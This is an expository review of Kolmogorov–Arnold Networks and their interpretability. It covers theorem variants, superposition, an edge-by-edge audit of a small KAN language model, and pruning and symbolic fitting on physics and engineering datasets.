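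Later versions of the theorem need even fewer different functions. Noorizadegan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, recount that George Lorentz replaced all the outer functions with a single one in 1962. In 1965, David Sprecher showed that shifted and rescaled copies of one inner function are enough. The single outer curve then contains everything specific to f, as the last curve does in the digit example.

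Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, gives a version with only one hidden node, which works by interleaving decimals. For x = 0.37 and y = 0.52, the inner function spreads out the digits to give 3.07 and 5.02. The node then holds

$$\frac{3.07}{10}+\frac{5.02}{100}=0.3572$$

The digits of x are in the first and third places, and the digits of y are in the second and fourth. The node keeps every digit of both inputs, so one outgoing curve can compute any function of x and y.

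This version needs curves that jump. Just below x = 0.3, the digits of x are 2999…, so the inner function is close to 2.0909…, but at 0.3 it is 3. The outgoing curve that recovers y jumps from 1 to 0 at s = 0.5. Continuous curves can't recover both x and y from one node, because every continuous map from a square to a line sends at least two different points to the same value.

When f is continuous, Schmidt-Hieber also constructs an outer curve that is continuous on the node values it can receive. The inner function still jumps, and the outer curve can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the node value. With ten inputs, two node values 0.000034 apart can represent inputs that differ by half their range.

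With 2n + 1 nodes, all the curves can be continuous. Freedman (2024), in *The Proof of Kolmogorov-Arnold May Illuminate NN Learning*, compares the inner functions to irregular staircases. With two inputs, at least three of the five hidden sums are flat around almost every point, and the value of each flat sum identifies a small region of inputs. Assigning a third of f's value in that region to each of these three values gives a rough approximation of f. Repeating the step on the remaining error makes the approximation exact in the limit. Freedman writes that the inner map "does not try to learn anything".

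Suitable inner functions also exist arbitrarily close to any chosen continuous curves. The plot of an inner function could therefore look like a parabola while ripples too small to see carry the information that separates the inputs.

Noorizadegan and colleagues describe several ways in which trained KANs differ from the theorem. Training adapts the inner functions to the task, the splines are smooth, and nothing forces different regions of inputs to have different addresses. The layers can have any width and depth, and the nonlinearity is spread across all of them. Mathematicians have proved that the theorem's fixed inner functions cannot all have continuous slopes, so a KAN with ordinary cubic splines cannot reproduce the exact construction.

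However, smoothness rules out only an exact version. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) builds an approximate one from inner and outer functions with continuous slopes and curvatures. A KAN with fine enough grids could imitate such a construction, but training would not necessarily lead to it.

There is some evidence that training can produce related patterns in MLPs. In *Spontaneous Kolmogorov-Arnold Geometry in Shallow MLPs*, Freedman and Mulligan (2025) trained MLPs with one hidden layer on functions of three variables. When the functions were neither too easy nor too hard, many neurons became nearly flat around a given input, and which neurons did so varied from input to input. This resembles the staircases in the proof, but it does not show that the networks used lookup tables, and the experiment did not include KANs.

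### Do edge functions replace polysemantic neurons?

Some researchers expect polysemantic units to be less of a problem in KANs. *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models* says that KANs expose edge functions "instead of hidden-unit polysemanticity". Ruehle (2025), who co-wrote the original KAN paper, lists "less polysemantic neurons" among the advantages of KANs in the slides *Interpretable AI for Scientific Discovery*. A talk abstract, *Symbolic Regression, Sparsification, and Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, makes the same claim and describes KANs as networks that have undergone a principled sparsification. These claims are based on the architecture, not on measurements of what the nodes respond to.

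The best argument for this view is that each edge function acts on only one node. Suppose a network needs to apply one complicated curve to temperature and another to humidity. If each quantity has its own node, two outgoing edges can apply the curves. If one node holds temperature plus humidity and another holds their difference, no single edge can apply a curve to temperature alone, and the network first needs another layer to separate the two quantities. This creates pressure during training to give each quantity its own node. Activation functions create a similar pressure in MLPs, but it may be stronger in KANs because their edges can apply a wider range of functions to a separated quantity.

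A shortage of nodes works against this pressure. The temperature network has room for two nodes for its two quantities, but a language model may need to track far more features than it has nodes. In MLPs, sharing nodes is worthwhile because there are many rare features, and edge functions don't remove that reason to share.

A reader also can't learn what the nodes mean from the edge functions alone. In the digit example, the sawtooth describes one edge exactly, but a reader who does not know that s = x + 10y cannot tell that this edge extracts x. The ambiguity is now in what the plot's horizontal axis represents rather than in the neuron. KANs seem to expose edge functions without removing whatever polysemanticity their nodes have.

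### Sparse autoencoders on a KAN language model

Adler, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models using Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, provide the most direct evidence from a language model. They replaced a transformer's MLP blocks with KAN layers whose edge functions are polynomials. They used sparse autoencoders, which describe a network's activity with a few directions at a time, to extract features and trace them back to the polynomials.

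On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the KAN transformer reached a validation loss of 2.89, nearly the same as a baseline GPT-2 model with more parameters. A loss of 2.89 is roughly equivalent to picking the next piece of text from 18 equally likely options.

The sparse autoencoders could describe the activity with fewer features, but they then reproduced it less accurately. In a case study, Adler and colleagues identified polynomials responsible for processing sentiment and proposed changing selected edge polynomials to alter the model's outputs. This suggests that edge functions can be useful for finding and changing particular behaviours even if the nodes have no simple names.

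A team with access to every edge function still used sparse autoencoders to find features, so they apparently did not treat each node as a ready-made feature. This is only weak evidence of superposition in KANs, because such methods can find interpretable features even without superposition, as Barez and colleagues note. Polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition either, since they can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features.

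Sparse autoencoders could also miss the kind of packing in the digit example. A standard one detects a feature by measuring activity along a direction and applying a ReLU. From the single number s, it can separate high values from low ones, but it cannot recover x, which drops back to 0 nine times as s grows. *Beyond Linear Superposition* (Cheon, 2026) addresses a related limitation by replacing the ReLU with a learned curve for each feature. Cheon used this method to find climate features in an AI weather model. That work does not show what KAN nodes contain, but the method might detect packed features in them.

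### An experiment that would settle more

No published experiment seems to test for superposition in KANs, and few if any studies examine what their hidden nodes respond to. Elhage and colleagues compared two toy networks that differed only in whether the output had a ReLU, and superposition appeared only in the one that did. Since the form of the output function mattered so much, letting a network learn that function could plausibly increase or reduce superposition.

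A KAN version of the toy model could have 20 independent features and only five nodes in its narrowest layer. A [20,5,20,20] KAN would work because it includes the original model as a special case, in which the first two layers are linear and the last applies a ReLU to each value. Researchers would train both models to reproduce the 20 features while varying how often the features occur, the KAN's grid size, and the amount of noise added to the five nodes.

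One would then need to count how many features the five nodes represent. *Emergent phases of superposition* does this for the original model with a formula based on the length of each feature's direction. If five features have directions of equal length and the other 15 have length zero, the count is 5. Features in a KAN have no fixed direction, because the incoming edge functions can be curves. In place of a direction, one could use the change in the five node values when a feature goes from absent to fully present, and check separately that the output recovers the feature.

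If the KAN recovered more than five features from the five nodes, it would be using superposition. If it recovered more features as its grid became finer, flexible edges would be making it easier to fit more features into the same nodes. If it gave five features their own nodes and dropped the rest, its nodes would be easy to read, but its errors might be larger than the original model's. The comparison should also include networks with equal errors, because a network can always avoid superposition by representing fewer features.

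Researchers could run a similar test on a trained language model. They could sort many texts by the value each produces at one node, then look for shared meanings throughout the range, not only at the top. If values near 2 went with French text and values near 5 with chemical formulas, they could change the node's value from 2 to 5 while the model processed French and check whether later layers began to treat the text as chemistry.

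## An audit of all 884,736 edge functions in a small language model

In *Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Small Language Models*, Alves and Vicente (2026) trained a language model with KAN layers, reconstructed the curve on each of its 884,736 edges, and measured every curve the same way. This appears to be the largest attempt so far to read a KAN edge by edge, but nobody seems to have checked what the hidden nodes of a large KAN respond to.

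### The model

The model is a transformer with six layers, and it represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 384 numbers. In an ordinary transformer of this size, each MLP has 1,536 neurons. Alves and Vicente kept the attention layers but replaced each MLP with a single KAN layer, which uses 147,456 edge functions to turn the 384 numbers into 384 new ones.

The grid size is 2, so each edge function has six learned numbers: five spline coefficients and the weight of the fixed curve b. Together, the edge functions hold about 5.3 million of the model's 9.8 million learned numbers.

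The training data, GuppyLM, consists of 60,000 short exchanges with a chatbot that talks like a fish, and contains only 2,393 different tokens. After training, the model's loss on new exchanges was 0.288, roughly equivalent to choosing the next token from 1.3 equally likely options. For a simple table of which token tends to follow which, the equivalent figure is about 35. The model had therefore learned its task well, though the task is very narrow.

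None of the 884,736 edge functions has a named input variable, because attention mixes information from other tokens into the inputs of even the first KAN layer.

### Four ways to measure a curve

Alves and Vicente evaluated each edge function f at 200 points across its grid. They then measured how far it departs from a straight line:

$$\text{nonlinearity}=\frac{\lVert f-f_{\text{lin}}\rVert}{\lVert f\rVert}$$

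Here f_lin is the best-fitting straight line, and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared values at the 200 points. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. A straight line scores 0, and the parabola x² scores 0.67 between −1 and 1. With a cut-off of 0.1, 87.8% of the edges counted as nonlinear.

This percentage depends on the cut-off. When Alves and Vicente repeated the audit with three seeds, it was 97.3% with a cut-off of 0.05 and 66.8% with 0.2. The score also changes if a curve moves up or down. The curve x² + 3 has the same bend as x² but scores only 0.09, because the constant makes the denominator larger. Other curves can cancel such a shift, so two networks that compute the same function can have different scores.

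The second measure, activity, is the typical height of a curve:

$$\text{activity}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{200}\sum_{m=1}^{200} f(x_m)^2}$$

Only 0.4% of the edges, or about 3,500, had an activity of 0.01 or less, so training alone had not switched off any large part of the network. But the other 99.6% are not necessarily useful, since an edge whose function is a flat line at 0.5 has an activity of 0.5 even though it passes on no information.

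The third measure comes from functional principal component analysis, a method that looks for a few standard curves, called components, whose multiples can be added together to build all the others. In each layer, four components accounted for 99.9% of the variance between the curves. *KAN for Language Models*, Alves's slides from an earlier stage of the project, lists the shares as 60–62% for the strongest component, 30–32% for the second, 7% for the third and less than 0.3% for the fourth.

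Finally, Alves and Vicente took the 50 most active edges in each layer and tried to fit each edge's curve with a formula from a library of six smooth functions. They counted a fit as successful if it left at most 1% of the curve's variance unexplained, and 280 of the 300 edges (93.3%) met that standard. They present these fits as good approximations over the range the curves cover and do not claim to have discovered laws.

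### What training changed

These results could reflect what the model learned, or they could follow from the way Alves and Vicente built it. To distinguish the two explanations, they also audited an untrained network, whose coefficients were still random. They then repeated the audit on five models with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, trained on BabyLM, about ten million words of the kind of language children encounter.

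| | Trained on GuppyLM | Trained on BabyLM | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median nonlinearity | 0.281 | 0.294 | 0.272 |
| Edges with nonlinearity above 0.1 | 87.8% | 88.4% | 88.7% |
| Inactive edges | 0.40% | 0.44% | 0.52% |
| Variance in four components | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Most active edges fitted by a formula | 93.3% | 92.8% | 64.3% |

Only the last row depends much on training. The untrained network has slightly more nonlinear edges than the trained ones, probably because every edge contains the fixed curve b, which alone scores about 0.23 on inputs between −1 and 1. For an edge to count as straight, its spline would have to cancel that bend.

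The 99.9% figure is also a consequence of the design. A curve with six adjustable numbers can vary in at most six independent ways, so four components were likely to capture most of the variation. An earlier draft reported 82.3% for untrained networks, which would have suggested that the simplicity came from training, but Alves and Vicente could not reproduce that figure and withdrew it.

Training seems to make the most active edges smoother, since it raises the share of them that a formula fits from about 64% to 93%. But this measure covers only 300 edges, or 0.03% of the total, and doesn't show how regular the rest are.

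GuppyLM had learned to talk like a fish and the BabyLM models had learned ordinary English, yet their edges look almost the same in every row of the table. This agreement shows that the results are repeatable and don't depend on a peculiar dataset. It also shows that these statistics are a poor guide to what a model has learned.

### The comparison with an MLP

An MLP has no edge functions, but varying one input while holding the others at zero and recording one output gives a similar curve. Alves and Vicente did this with the MLP layers of an ordinary transformer trained on the same fish exchanges. The median nonlinearity of these curves was 0.268, compared with 0.281 for the KAN. In the first MLP layer of a larger transformer trained on Wikipedia articles, the median was 0.293. The KAN's curves are therefore not unusually nonlinear.

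Unlike the KAN's edge functions, the MLP's curves change when the other inputs change, so no single plot shows the effect of one input. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and x₂ is zero, the curve for x₁ is flat up to 0 and then rises. With x₂ = 2, it starts to rise at −2 instead, and with x₂ = −5 it is flat over the whole range from −2 to 2 that Alves and Vicente plotted.

The amount an edge function in a KAN layer adds to its node depends only on that edge's own input. If an engineer lowers the curve by 0.2 at some input value, the node's value will fall by exactly 0.2 whenever the input takes that value, whatever the other inputs are. The audit establishes this advantage for all 884,736 edges, and the advantage does not depend on how smooth the curves are or whether they match a formula.

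### A few shapes and millions of weights

The component analysis seems to offer a shortcut, because a reader could study four shapes instead of 147,456 curves. To see how far this helps, suppose the components describe every curve in a layer perfectly. The edge function from input i to node j is then

$$\phi_{ji}(x)=m(x)+\sum_{k=1}^{4}a_{jik}\,p_k(x)$$

where m is the average curve, p₁ to p₄ are the components, and the weight a_jik is the amount of component k on that edge. Adding up the edges gives the node's value:

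$$s_j=\sum_i m(x_i)+\sum_{k=1}^{4}\sum_i a_{jik}\,p_k(x_i)$$

A reader could learn the five curves m, p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ in a minute. But the curves are the same on every edge (up to the scale of each input), so only the weights distinguish one edge from another. Each edge has four weights, for a total of about 3.5 million across the network's edges. The layer applies fixed functions to its inputs, multiplies the results by learned weights and adds them up, which is the similarity to MLPs that Hou and colleagues pointed out.

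The more alike the curves are, the less a reader learns from looking at more of them. The audited model's curves are simple, so its information about language must lie largely in how it combines them, which the plots do not summarise.

### Finer grids make the curves harder to name

Alves and Vicente then trained the same model with finer grids. They trained the larger versions for longer, until the loss stopped improving.

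| Grid size | Spline coefficients per edge | Loss | Variance in four components | Most active edges fitted by a formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 0.288 | 99.9% | 97% |
| 5 | 8 | 0.312 | 91% | 18.7% |
| 10 | 13 | 0.371 | 75% | 13.3% |
| 20 | 23 | 3.02 | 62% | 1% |

Going from grid size 2 to 5 adds only three coefficients per edge, but the number of successful fits drops from about 291 of 300 to 56. Many KANs have even finer grids than size 5, which was the example setting used earlier for counting the learned numbers in a KAN. Alves and Vicente therefore limit their claim about readable curves to KANs with coarse grids.

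They consider the first three losses comparable and so rule out poor training as an explanation for the change. This seems right for grid size 5, where the loss is only 0.024 higher than at grid size 2. At grid size 10 it is 0.083 higher, a larger increase than removing the less active half of the edges causes in the grid-2 model. Poor training may therefore explain part of the decline at that size. The network with grid size 20 failed to train properly, so its figures mainly show that such networks are hard to train.

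Untrained networks help separate the effect of the grid from that of learning. At grid size 5, four components capture 91% of the variance in both untrained and trained networks. At grid size 10, they capture 65% in untrained networks and 75% in trained ones. Training therefore made the curves somewhat more alike at grid size 10, but most of the loss of simplicity comes from the larger grid, which gives the curves more freedom to bend.

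In this language model, the coarsest grid gave both the simplest curves and the lowest loss, so there was no trade-off between readability and accuracy. There may be one in other tasks. Liu and colleagues present finer grids as a way to make KANs more accurate, and on the running example they refined the grid from 3 points to 1,000 during training. In *SHARe-KAN*, Smith (2025) trained a KAN to find objects in photographs, using features from an ordinary image network. Its accuracy score was 71% with grid size 5, 85% with 10 and 80% with 20. Grid size 10 was the most accurate for that task, but at that size few of the language model's strongest curves still matched a formula.

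A curve can stay readable on a fine grid. If the data come from a sine, more intervals can let the spline follow the sine more closely, and a reader will still recognise it. The running example has simple one-variable pieces for the splines to fit, but there may be none behind the fish chatbot's 384 unnamed numbers. The extra coefficients can then produce bends that help the model slightly without resembling any standard function.

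### How many edges the model can do without

If most of the edges did nothing useful, a reader could ignore them. Alves and Vicente tested this by ranking the edges by activity and setting the least active to zero, without retraining the model. They compared this with removing edges at random, and with removing neurons from the MLP version of the model. The table shows the loss after each cut.

| Share removed | KAN, least active edges | KAN, random edges | MLP, least active neurons | MLP, random neurons |
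|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 10% | 0.282 | 0.294 | 0.273 | 0.272 |
| 20% | 0.285 | 0.335 | 0.276 | 0.274 |
| 30% | 0.290 | 0.480 | 0.283 | 0.281 |
| 40% | 0.302 | 0.873 | 0.299 | 0.313 |
| 50% | 0.355 | 1.873 | 0.358 | 0.506 |

Alves and Vicente could remove 20–25% of the KAN's edges while raising its loss by less than 0.005 nats. A rise of 0.005 nats means the probability the model gives to the correct next token typically falls by about half a percent. Removing a random 10% of edges does more damage than removing the least active 30%, so activity is a useful guide to which edges matter. Alves and Vicente calculated activity from the curves alone, whereas finding the least active neurons in the MLP required running text through it.

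But the MLP tolerates cuts of the same size about equally well. A 40% cut adds 0.020 to the KAN's loss and 0.029 to the MLP's. Ranking the MLP's neurons by the size of their weights works much worse, and a 40% cut then raises the loss to 0.808. So the KAN's ability to lose a fifth of its parts without much harm does not show that its computation is concentrated in fewer places than an MLP's.

After a 30% cut, about 619,000 edges remain, still far too many curves for a person to keep in mind at once. Each node still receives an average of 269 curves. Viewing every original curve for one second would take about ten days without a break, and viewing the remaining ones would take about seven.

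The deeper cuts are good evidence of distributed computation. Increasing the share of edges removed from 40% to 50% cuts about 88,000 more edges, all less active than the half that remains. This raises the loss by 0.053, an average of about 0.0000006 per edge. A reader who examined any one of these edges would have good reason to dismiss it, even though removing them all makes the model noticeably worse.

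The cuts do not show how few edges the task requires, because Alves and Vicente did not retrain the model afterward. Retraining mattered in Smith's photograph network. The first version of Smith's paper reported that removing the 10% of edges with the smallest coefficients cut the accuracy score from 85% to 45%, and it compared the network to a hologram, in which every part of the picture depends on the whole plate. The revised version drops this comparison and adds experiments in which further training after pruning recovered accuracy. The trained network depended on most of its edges, but the remaining edges could learn to replace those removed.

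For this reason, many KAN researchers see sparsity as the solution. *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) notes that larger KANs become hard to interpret, like standard networks, and proposes learning during training which parts of a network can be removed. The audited language model was not trained to be sparse, and small KANs that are can shrink much further.

### From curves to behaviour

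The loss in these tests is an average over thousands of tokens, so it shows which edges the model needs for its task as a whole. Any single prediction may depend on far fewer edges. To find out whether it does, one would look for a circuit, which Barez and colleagues describe as a graph of interacting components that shows how a model implements a behaviour.

The audit does not show which parts of the network produce a particular output. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) identifies these parts in a five-layer language model trained on simple children's stories. The model has wide MLP layers in which only a few neurons can be active at a time, and a median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce an individual prediction. That number does not carry over to KANs, because the model has no edge functions and its design favours small circuits.

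Alves and Vicente did not attempt this. They caution that claims about circuits would need separate interventions, in which researchers change chosen edges and check the effect on behaviour. Their pruning is also an intervention, but it tests only whether weak edges matter for the overall loss, not whether some group of edges tracks who is speaking or makes the chatbot mention water. Alves leaves the search for edges that separate fish talk from general language to future work. Adler and colleagues came closer to addressing this kind of question in their sentiment study.

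The audit would also be harder to extend to larger models. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 12 layers with a width of 768. With the same kind of KAN layer, it would have about 7.1 million edge functions, and looking at each for one second would take 82 days. Alves calls a full study of the edges at that width infeasible. A computer could still calculate summary statistics for all of them, but those statistics barely differed between a fish chatbot and a model of ordinary English, or, for the most part, between either of them and a network with random coefficients.

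The audited model also performed somewhat worse than its MLP counterpart, and Alves and Vicente found that none of the KAN variants they tried had a consistent advantage on standard language benchmarks.

Nobody seems to have published an independent replication or a reply by December 2026. One reason may be that few researchers use KANs for language. *A KAN-based Non-linear Factorization for Embedding Layer Compression* (2026) calls such applications scarce and suggests that unstable training and the lack of smoothness in language data make them difficult. However, ACS-USP's *KAN-LM Study* (2026) publicly provides 128 files of trained networks, including the versions with finer grids and those trained on BabyLM, so other researchers could repeat the measurements or look for circuits without training a new model.

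## Pruning a network until its graph can be read

Alves and Vicente removed weak edges from a language model that had not been trained to make edges weak. Liu and colleagues add a penalty during training that shrinks many edge functions almost to zero, and then delete the nodes that no longer matter. Their claim that KANs are readable is about the networks left after this procedure, so it matters how small those networks are and how much accuracy they lose.

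### From fifteen edge functions to three

The procedure measures the size of an edge function by its average absolute output over N training inputs:

$$|\phi|_1=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s=1}^{N}\left|\phi(x^{(s)})\right|$$

In the running example, exp(sin(πx) + y²), if x and y are spread evenly between −1 and 1, the sine has a size of 0.64, the parabola 0.33 and the exponential 1.85.

Adding up the sizes in a layer gives the layer's total, |Φ|₁. Penalising this total is the usual way to encourage sparsity in MLPs, where the penalty applies to the weights. Liu and colleagues found it insufficient for KANs. The total is 4 whether one edge has size 4 and three have size 0, or all four have size 1. They therefore also penalise the entropy of the layer, which is low when a few edges hold most of the total:

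$$S(\Phi)=-\sum_{i,j}\frac{|\phi_{ij}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}\log\frac{|\phi_{ij}|_1}{|\Phi|_1}$$

The entropy is 0 for the single large edge and log 4, or about 1.39, for the four equal ones. With the usual settings, training then minimises

$$\text{prediction loss}+\lambda\sum_{l}\big(|\Phi_l|_1+S(\Phi_l)\big)$$

where l runs over the layers and λ sets the strength of the penalty, typically 0.01 or 0.001.

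A [2,5,1] network can compute the running example with one hidden node and leave the other four unused. It can also compute sin(πx) + y² at all five nodes and have each outgoing edge supply a fifth of the exponential. The predictions are identical, but the sizes and entropies add up to about 3.5 in the first case and 10.6 in the second. With λ = 0.01, the training loss is 0.07 lower in the first case.

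After training, each hidden node gets two scores. The incoming score is the size of the largest edge function entering the node, and the outgoing score is the size of the largest one leaving it. Liu and colleagues keep the node only if both scores exceed 0.01. In the running example, four of the five hidden nodes fail this test, which leaves a [2,1,1] network. The remaining node's incoming score would be about 0.64 and its outgoing score about 1.85 if its curves were exactly the sine, the parabola and the exponential.

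The user then names the three curves, either by eye or from a list of suggestions ranked by fit. For each name, the software tries many values of a and b in c·f(ax + b) + d and finds c and d by linear regression. Finally, the user retrains the network, adjusting only these constants. The error falls to the limit of the computer's precision, and the software prints the original formula with π rounded to 3.14.

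That drop in error is strong evidence that the names are right, but it occurs only because the data came from an exact formula. Measurements contain noise, so a network with a wrongly named curve may predict them as well as one whose curves are named correctly.

Whether a hidden node passes the 0.01 threshold also depends on its scale. Dividing every curve entering a node by 1,000 and rescaling the outgoing curve to compensate can push the node below the threshold while leaving the output almost the same. This change also lowers the size penalty, because it makes the incoming curves smaller without making the outgoing curve's values larger. *KAN 2.0* (2024), a later paper by Ziming Liu and others, replaces the size with an attribution score that takes later layers into account.

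### Physics formulas

Liu and colleagues also tried pruning on 27 formulas from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. They started with networks five nodes wide and two to six layers deep, so a network with two inputs began with 15 to 115 edge functions. For comparison, they translated each formula into a KAN by hand, operation by operation. For five of the formulas, the table shows the smallest pruned shape with a typical error below 0.01.

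| Formula | Built by hand | Edges | Pruned | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/(1 + ab) | [2,2,2,2,2,1] | 18 | [2,2,1] | 6 |
| 1/(1 + ab) | [2,2,1,1] | 7 | [2,1,1] | 3 |
| √(1 + a² − 2a·cos(θ₁ − θ₂)) | [3,2,2,3,2,1,1] | 25 | [3,2,2,1] | 12 |
| a/((b − 1)² + (c − d)² + (e − f)²) | [6,4,2,1,1] | 35 | [6,4,1,1] | 29 |
| sin²(nθ/2)/sin²(θ/2) | [2,3,2,2,1,1] | 19 | [2,4,3,1] | 23 |

The pruned network's shape allows fewer edges than the hand-built network's for 16 formulas, the same number for 7 and more for 4. None of the pruned networks has more than 29 edges.

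The formula in the first row is the relativistic addition of velocities. The hand-built version needs five layers because it uses two to multiply a by b, one to invert 1 + ab, and two more to multiply the result by a + b. The two-layer network is possible because of the rapidity trick, which can be written as an identity for the hyperbolic tangent:

$$\frac{u+v}{1+uv}=\tanh(\operatorname{artanh}u+\operatorname{artanh}v)$$

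The paper misprints artanh, the inverse of tanh, as arctan. For u = v = 0.5, the fraction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. On the right-hand side, artanh 0.5 is about 0.549, the sum is 1.099, and its tanh is also 0.8.

The identity needs only one hidden node, but the pruned network has two. The second may be there because of the splines rather than the physics. Artanh grows without limit as a velocity approaches 1, the speed of light, so a spline cannot fit it all the way to that limit, and a second node could correct part of the error.

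The formula 1/(1 + ab) also illustrates why Liu and colleagues think such compression can make interpretability "subtle". For positive inputs, a [2,1,1] network can add log a and log b to get s, then apply the single curve 1/(1 + eˢ). A reader would see two logarithms and an S-shaped curve, with no separate step for the multiplication, the addition of 1 or the division. A physicist who knows about rapidity may find the shorter network for velocities more illuminating than the longer one, but a reader without that concept may find it harder to understand, even though it has a third as many edges.

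Another experiment used 15 special functions of two variables, such as Bessel functions, which have no known formula made of one-variable functions and sums. Pruning produced networks with at most 12 edges for 14 of them, again with errors below 0.01. The exception, the modified Bessel function of the first kind, needed 29. Liu and colleagues leave open what these compact networks mean mathematically, so even a graph small enough to draw on a page can lack an explanation.

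### Knots and electrons

Liu and colleagues also simplified their knot network by training a new [3,1,14] network on only the three inputs with the darkest edges. This reduced the number of edge functions from 31 to 17 and the accuracy from 81.6% to 78.2%.

The shading also ranked the real part of the meridional translation as the most important input, whereas Google DeepMind's earlier analysis, using attribution methods, had ranked the imaginary part first. Liu and colleagues tested this by predicting the signature from one input at a time. The real part alone gave 65.0% accuracy and the imaginary part 43.8%, which supports the KAN's ranking. But the network had only one hidden node from the start, so this success does not show that pruning can find a simple graph inside a complicated network.

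A better test of that comes from physics, where the task was to predict whether electrons in a material spread out or stay in one place. Liu and colleagues first trained a [4,2,1,1] network, which was right about 75% of the time. A [4,3,1,1] network reached 98.4%, and still reached 97.7% after they pruned it to [4,2,1,1]. The smaller shape was therefore large enough for the task, but training a network of that shape from the start did not produce the more accurate solution. This is a good reason to train a larger network than necessary and then prune it.

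The boundary between the two kinds of behaviour is known to be E + eᵖ = λ·cosh p, where E is the electron's energy and p and λ describe the material. Automatically naming the larger network's curves gave a long formula of nested sines, arctangents, a hyperbolic tangent and an exponential, with 97.1% accuracy. Liu and colleagues chose simpler functions by hand and got shorter formulas that were roughly 95% to 98% accurate, but none of them is the true equation. The pruned network had only 11 edge functions, and the person reading it could have known what to look for.

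The result was closer on a simpler version of the problem, whose boundary is αE + 2λ − 2 = 0. The network's formula had seven terms, and the three largest were the right ones: 21.06αE, 45.13λ and −54.45. Dividing by 21.06 and dropping the other four gives αE + 2.14λ − 2.59, which has the correct structure but a constant about 30% too large.

### Structure above the single edge

A graph with few edges is easier to read if the edges form recognisable groups. *KAN 2.0* adds several tools for this, including a node that multiplies its inputs instead of adding them. A network with such a node learns xy with straight-line edge functions and one multiplication, so a reader no longer has to recognise a product in a sum of squares.

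Users can also supply structure by forbidding connections between groups of nodes, which divides the network into modules, or by adding inputs. A network needs five edge functions to represent the formula for relativistic mass if its inputs are the rest mass, the velocity and the speed of light. If it also receives two standard combinations of these quantities, it needs only two edge functions, although with another seed it used three and had a larger error. The graph is smaller because physicists had already worked out which combinations are useful.

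Another tool reorders the nodes so that strongly connected ones sit close together. In one test, each of five outputs compared a different pair of input bits. Reordering revealed the five separate groups in both a KAN and an MLP, though the KAN's groups were simpler. In a second test, the task was to find the majority within each of three groups of three bits, then the majority of those three results. The groups were visible in the KAN even before reordering, but the overall structure of the MLP stayed unclear. These tests show some advantage for KANs, though both tasks were designed to be modular.

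The tree converter looks for groups of inputs that affect the output only through a single quantity. Consider

$$f=(x_1^2+x_2^2)^2+(x_3^2+x_4^2)^2$$

The slope of f in x₁ is 4x₁(x₁² + x₂²), and the slope in x₂ is 4x₂(x₁² + x₂²). Their ratio is x₁/x₂, which doesn't depend on x₃ or x₄, so x₁ and x₂ act through one shared quantity, here x₁² + x₂². The converter repeats this test on larger groups to turn the function into a tree.

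The converter uses only the network's outputs and their derivatives, not its edge functions. It found the correct tree for this formula from both a trained KAN and a trained MLP. *KAN 2.0* warns that the result can depend on the seed and on the threshold for treating two ratios as equal. The test also relies on second derivatives, which can be wrong even when the outputs are accurate. For example, adding 0.001·sin(1000x) to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its second derivative by up to 1,000.

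### Choosing edges and depth during training

Newer methods decide which parts to keep while the network is still learning. Bagrow and Bongard (2025), in *Multi-Exit Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, attach an output to every layer and train all the outputs together. If an early output predicts best, the later layers are unnecessary. Their networks beat ordinary KANs of the same shape on nine of the ten Feynman formulas tested, and in half the cases the best output was not the last one.

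An early exit can also be the most accurate because the deeper layers trained badly. On the aircraft wing noise data, the best output came straight from the five inputs and was a plain sum of five curves, which a reader could understand completely. Its typical error was 5.1 decibels, compared with 7.1 for an ordinary KAN with two hidden layers. But in later experiments by Bagrow and Bongard, an ordinary KAN with one hidden layer reached 2.05 decibels on the same task. Cheon and colleagues had also found that this task depends heavily on interactions between inputs, and the sum of five curves was readable because it left them out.

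*Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* puts a gate on each edge, and training can remove an edge by closing its gate. Gates alone made networks smaller but less accurate on all ten formulas of a standard benchmark. For sin(x + y²), a gated network learned the right curves in its first layer but spread the sine over the next two layers. Results were much better when training could also adjust the network's depth, through early outputs or connections that skip layers. On concrete-strength data, one such combination ended with 64 contributing edges and a typical error of 4.87 megapascals, compared with 351 edges and 4.91 for an ordinary KAN.

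In softly symbolified KANs, which Bagrow and Bongard introduced, training also selects the form of each curve. Every edge starts with several standard functions and a spline, each with its own gate, and the training loss includes a penalty for every learned number behind an open gate. With the 659 training examples of the concrete data, an extra number has to reduce the squared error by about 1% to offset its penalty. A spline has 15 numbers, so it has to reduce the error by about 14%. The typical network for this task kept no splines.

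The concrete network started with 448 edge functions, and a median of 61 remained active. It explained 89.4% of the variation in strength, down from 91.5%. A single standard function matched 77.8% of the important edges to within 1% of their typical variation, compared with none in the ordinary KAN. The smaller network's predictions were also more plausible. Concrete normally gets stronger as it ages, but the ordinary KAN predicted a noticeable loss of strength for 63.5% of recipes, while the symbolified one did so for 8.8%. Bagrow and Bongard caution that the two kinds of network also differed in their training loss and penalties, so the formulas may not be the reason.

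Explaining a prediction still takes work. For one recipe, the symbolified network predicted that strength would grow by 24.7 megapascals between day 3 and day 365. The most important hidden node contributed 14.2 megapascals of this growth, and other nodes contributed the rest. Bagrow and Bongard point out that a network's overall formula can be cumbersome even when every curve in it has a short formula. They leave open the question of when interpretable components produce an interpretable model.

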